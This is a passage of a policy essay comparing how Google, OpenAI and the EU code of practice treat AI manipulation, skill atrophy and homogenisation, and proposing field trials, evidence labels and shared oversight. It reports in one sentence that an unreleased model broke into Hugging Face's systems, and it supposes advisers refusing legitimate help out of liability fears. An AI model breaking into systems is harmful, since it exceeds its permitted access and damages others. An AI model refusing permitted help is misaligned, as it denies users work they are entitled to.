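Google assesses a new frontier model against this threshold before its first release and uses monitoring afterwards. Before releasing a model that reaches the threshold, Google requires internal approval and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google labels the threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) connected it to the company's trials of manipulation, so in this case experiments with people can inform release decisions.

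The threshold covers only part of the problem. Google treats manipulation as misuse by "threat actors", which describes a propagandist better than a developer whose own adviser quietly favours its products. The framework also has a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe, but it applies this level only to biological weapons and some other risks, not to manipulation.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its main framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It now deals with persuasion through rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected to the removal.

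In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet European and Californian requirements. It again includes manipulation, now as one of four systemic risks, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework sets three risk tiers for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than model evaluations before release.

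A chatbot that changed opinions strongly in an assigned conversation had almost no effect over eight weeks of ordinary use, and a test before release would have missed that difference. Monitoring logs after release can reveal a coordinated campaign, but the logs rarely show whether a user who asked about pensions bought the wrong one. A short trial with a hidden sponsor can measure that directly, and it could run before release.

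OpenAI's position may change again, as the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The reasons concerned hacking. A new model, Astra, seemed close to a critical level of cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors the training of its most capable models, which takes about 20% extra computing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 framework in September 2026.

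### The EU code, and the missing duty to test for atrophy

The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and following a voluntary code of practice is one way to meet them. Under the code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider carries out a full risk assessment before placing a model on the market and monitors the model afterwards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that providers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

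Atrophy and homogenisation aren't on that list, and neither company's framework has a category for them. But under the code, providers also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and societal well-being (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). A provider could decide that a nationwide loss of skill or variety is such a risk. Providers are also supposed to consider how quickly people are adopting their models, which matters for homogenisation.

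However, the Act's definition of systemic risk centres on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The chairs who drafted the code expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. Students in the Turkish experiment learned less with GPT-4, which is now far from the frontier. An old model can also make people think alike if enough of them use it. A provider could therefore reasonably argue that these harms fall outside the definition.

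OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) would exclude them more clearly. It tracks risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Atrophy could conceivably be that costly. If it reduced the output of a $100 trillion world economy by 0.3%, the loss would be $300 billion a year, though nobody has shown an effect of that size. But atrophy would build up slowly, and people can often relearn a skill, so it probably wouldn't count as "instantaneous or irremediable".

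Keeping slow harms out of a framework designed for emergencies makes sense, because a threshold that stops a release is a poor tool against an effect that nobody can measure until two years later. Some other process then has to measure these harms, but no rule in these documents creates one.

### Proposals for a wider system

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a process. It distinguishes a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term results of its use (second-order effects). To measure second-order effects, it recommends field tests in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system in several sessions over days or weeks, with random assignment and observation of what people do next. Alongside these tests, red teams would deliberately try to make the system fail. The field tests could then show whether the failures that red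 teams find also occur in normal use.

Schwartz and colleagues suggest that universities, companies and civil society groups run shared testing hubs. An organisation would bring a question, such as whether an adviser weakens trainee nurses' judgment, and members of the public would enrol as participants. A hub could keep the ethics approval, recruitment and secure software in place between studies, which would lower the cost of each one. Weeks of testing would still be too short to detect most atrophy. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from thousands of people does not automatically produce a finding about society.

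The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tried a similar combination in its ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), launched in 2024, which used model tests, red teaming and field tests. The pilot used modest tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television series without spoilers, so it was more a trial of the method than a measurement of harm to society.

Reuel and colleagues recommend standard reporting templates, stable funding for outside evaluators, and legal protection for developers who report bad results in good faith. Legal protection would help because a company that tests for atrophy creates evidence against itself if it finds any.

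Public labels are further along, because ImpactBench already publishes one, though its grades describe the model's behaviour and not its users. A label could make that clear by stating the kind of evidence behind each result, as in this invented example:

| Effect | Best evidence so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors | 500 test cases | 4% of answers |
| Overreliance | Trial with 600 people | Followed 35% of wrong advice they could have caught |
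| Atrophy | Behaviour score only | Did the user's work in 70% of tests; effect on skill unknown |
| Homogenisation | None | Unknown |

"Unknown" is useful information for a school that is choosing an adviser, and it gives the developer a reason to run the missing study.

### One score or a profile?

A single score is easier to use than a table of separate scores, which most people won't read, but it depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Suppose adviser A scores 90 for accuracy and 40 for supporting learning, while adviser B scores 70 for both. With equal weights, B wins 70 to 65. If accuracy counts three times as much, A wins 77.5 to 70. An emergency doctor and a first-year student should probably choose differently, so the table serves them better. A regulator could add minimum standards for particular uses, so that excellent accuracy can't make up for manipulating children.

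Somebody also has to decide which effects count as harms. One person is glad to forget how to do a tax return, while another sees it as a loss of independence. Reuel and colleagues warn that evaluations designed without the people affected can end up measuring the researchers' own assumptions. A reasonable starting point is to let adults decide about skills that matter only to themselves. A surgeon's skills also matter to patients, so patients and hospitals should have a say. Children can't yet judge which skills they will need, so parents and schools could decide for them, as they already do in other subjects.

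### How much lost skill is acceptable?

An adviser may be worth using even when everyone agrees that losing a skill is a harm. Suppose doctors who never used an adviser would diagnose 88% of cases correctly. The adviser is right in 90% of cases, and doctors with intact skills catch half of its errors without rejecting any correct advice, so together they get 95% right. Some years later, the doctors get only 80% right on their own and catch only a tenth of the adviser's errors.

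| | Before atrophy | After atrophy |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the adviser | 88% | 88% |
| With the adviser | 95% | 91% |
| With the adviser switched off | 88% | 80% |

Atrophy has cut the adviser's benefit by more than half, from 7 points to 3. But patients would still be better off with the adviser on average unless it were unavailable more than about 27% of the time, so withdrawing it would be a mistake. Having the doctors practice regularly without it would make more sense, since restoring their ability to catch errors could yield up to 4 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases.

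The average shouldn't be the only threshold, because a hospital also needs its staff to reach a minimum score without the AI in case of an outage. The calculation works only for skills that people value for their results. If Landes and colleagues are right, this excludes moral judgment.

### Who may read the logs?

Conversation logs are the fastest source of evidence after release and also the most intrusive, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. A developer can have a classifier count signs of harm so that nobody reads the conversations, but then outsiders can't check the classifier for false alarms.

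One compromise is to let independent assessors check a small sample of logs, with names removed, on the developer's premises. OpenAI's embedded assessors already work in a secure environment there, though for other purposes. Another is to recruit a panel of volunteers who share their conversations and also take unaided tests. A panel provides better evidence than logs alone because it connects what people ask with what later happens to them. However, people with the most to hide are unlikely to volunteer, and some of them may be at the greatest risk. Panels can therefore remove much of the need for access to logs, but probably not all of it.

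### Could protecting variety become control of thought?

A regulator that required advisers to keep opinions varied would have to decide which opinions to include. On economic policy, that would give the government influence over what millions of people read when they ask for advice. Advisers could also easily meet a target for diversity scores in bad ways, such as by adding false claims about vaccines.

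Leaving everything to developers isn't neutral either, because the way they train an adviser already determines which options it names first. Some remedies don't involve choosing opinions. An adviser can ask for the user's view before giving its own, or randomise the order of equally good options. Governments can make it easy to switch advisers and avoid buying the same one for every ministry. Someone must still judge which options are equally good, but doctors or engineers can keep making that judgment in their own fields. On political questions, it seems wiser for public bodies to publish measurements of variety without setting targets.

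### Who answers for use?

There is a good case for the view that developers should answer for how a model behaves, while schools, employers and users answer for how they use it. A developer can't tell whether a student who asks for an essay outline is practising for an exam or helping a younger brother. The school knows what its homework is for, and it can set supervised exams. Only a hospital can schedule shifts in which staff work without the adviser. If developers were liable for every lost skill, they might make advisers refuse help to people who had good reasons to want it.

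But the developer's choices shape use, as the two mathematics tutors in Turkey showed. A teacher can't easily achieve by telling students to be disciplined what a tutor achieves by withholding answers. Homogenisation fits the division even less well, because each school or employer sees only its own people and has no reason to notice that everyone else is getting the same advice.

Assigning each task to whoever can do it best would be more practical. The developer could offer schools a mode that withholds answers, report how often students switch it off, and give outside researchers a way to compare versions. The school would decide when to use that mode and test what its students can do alone. A public body would have to collect the results to detect effects that no single school can see.
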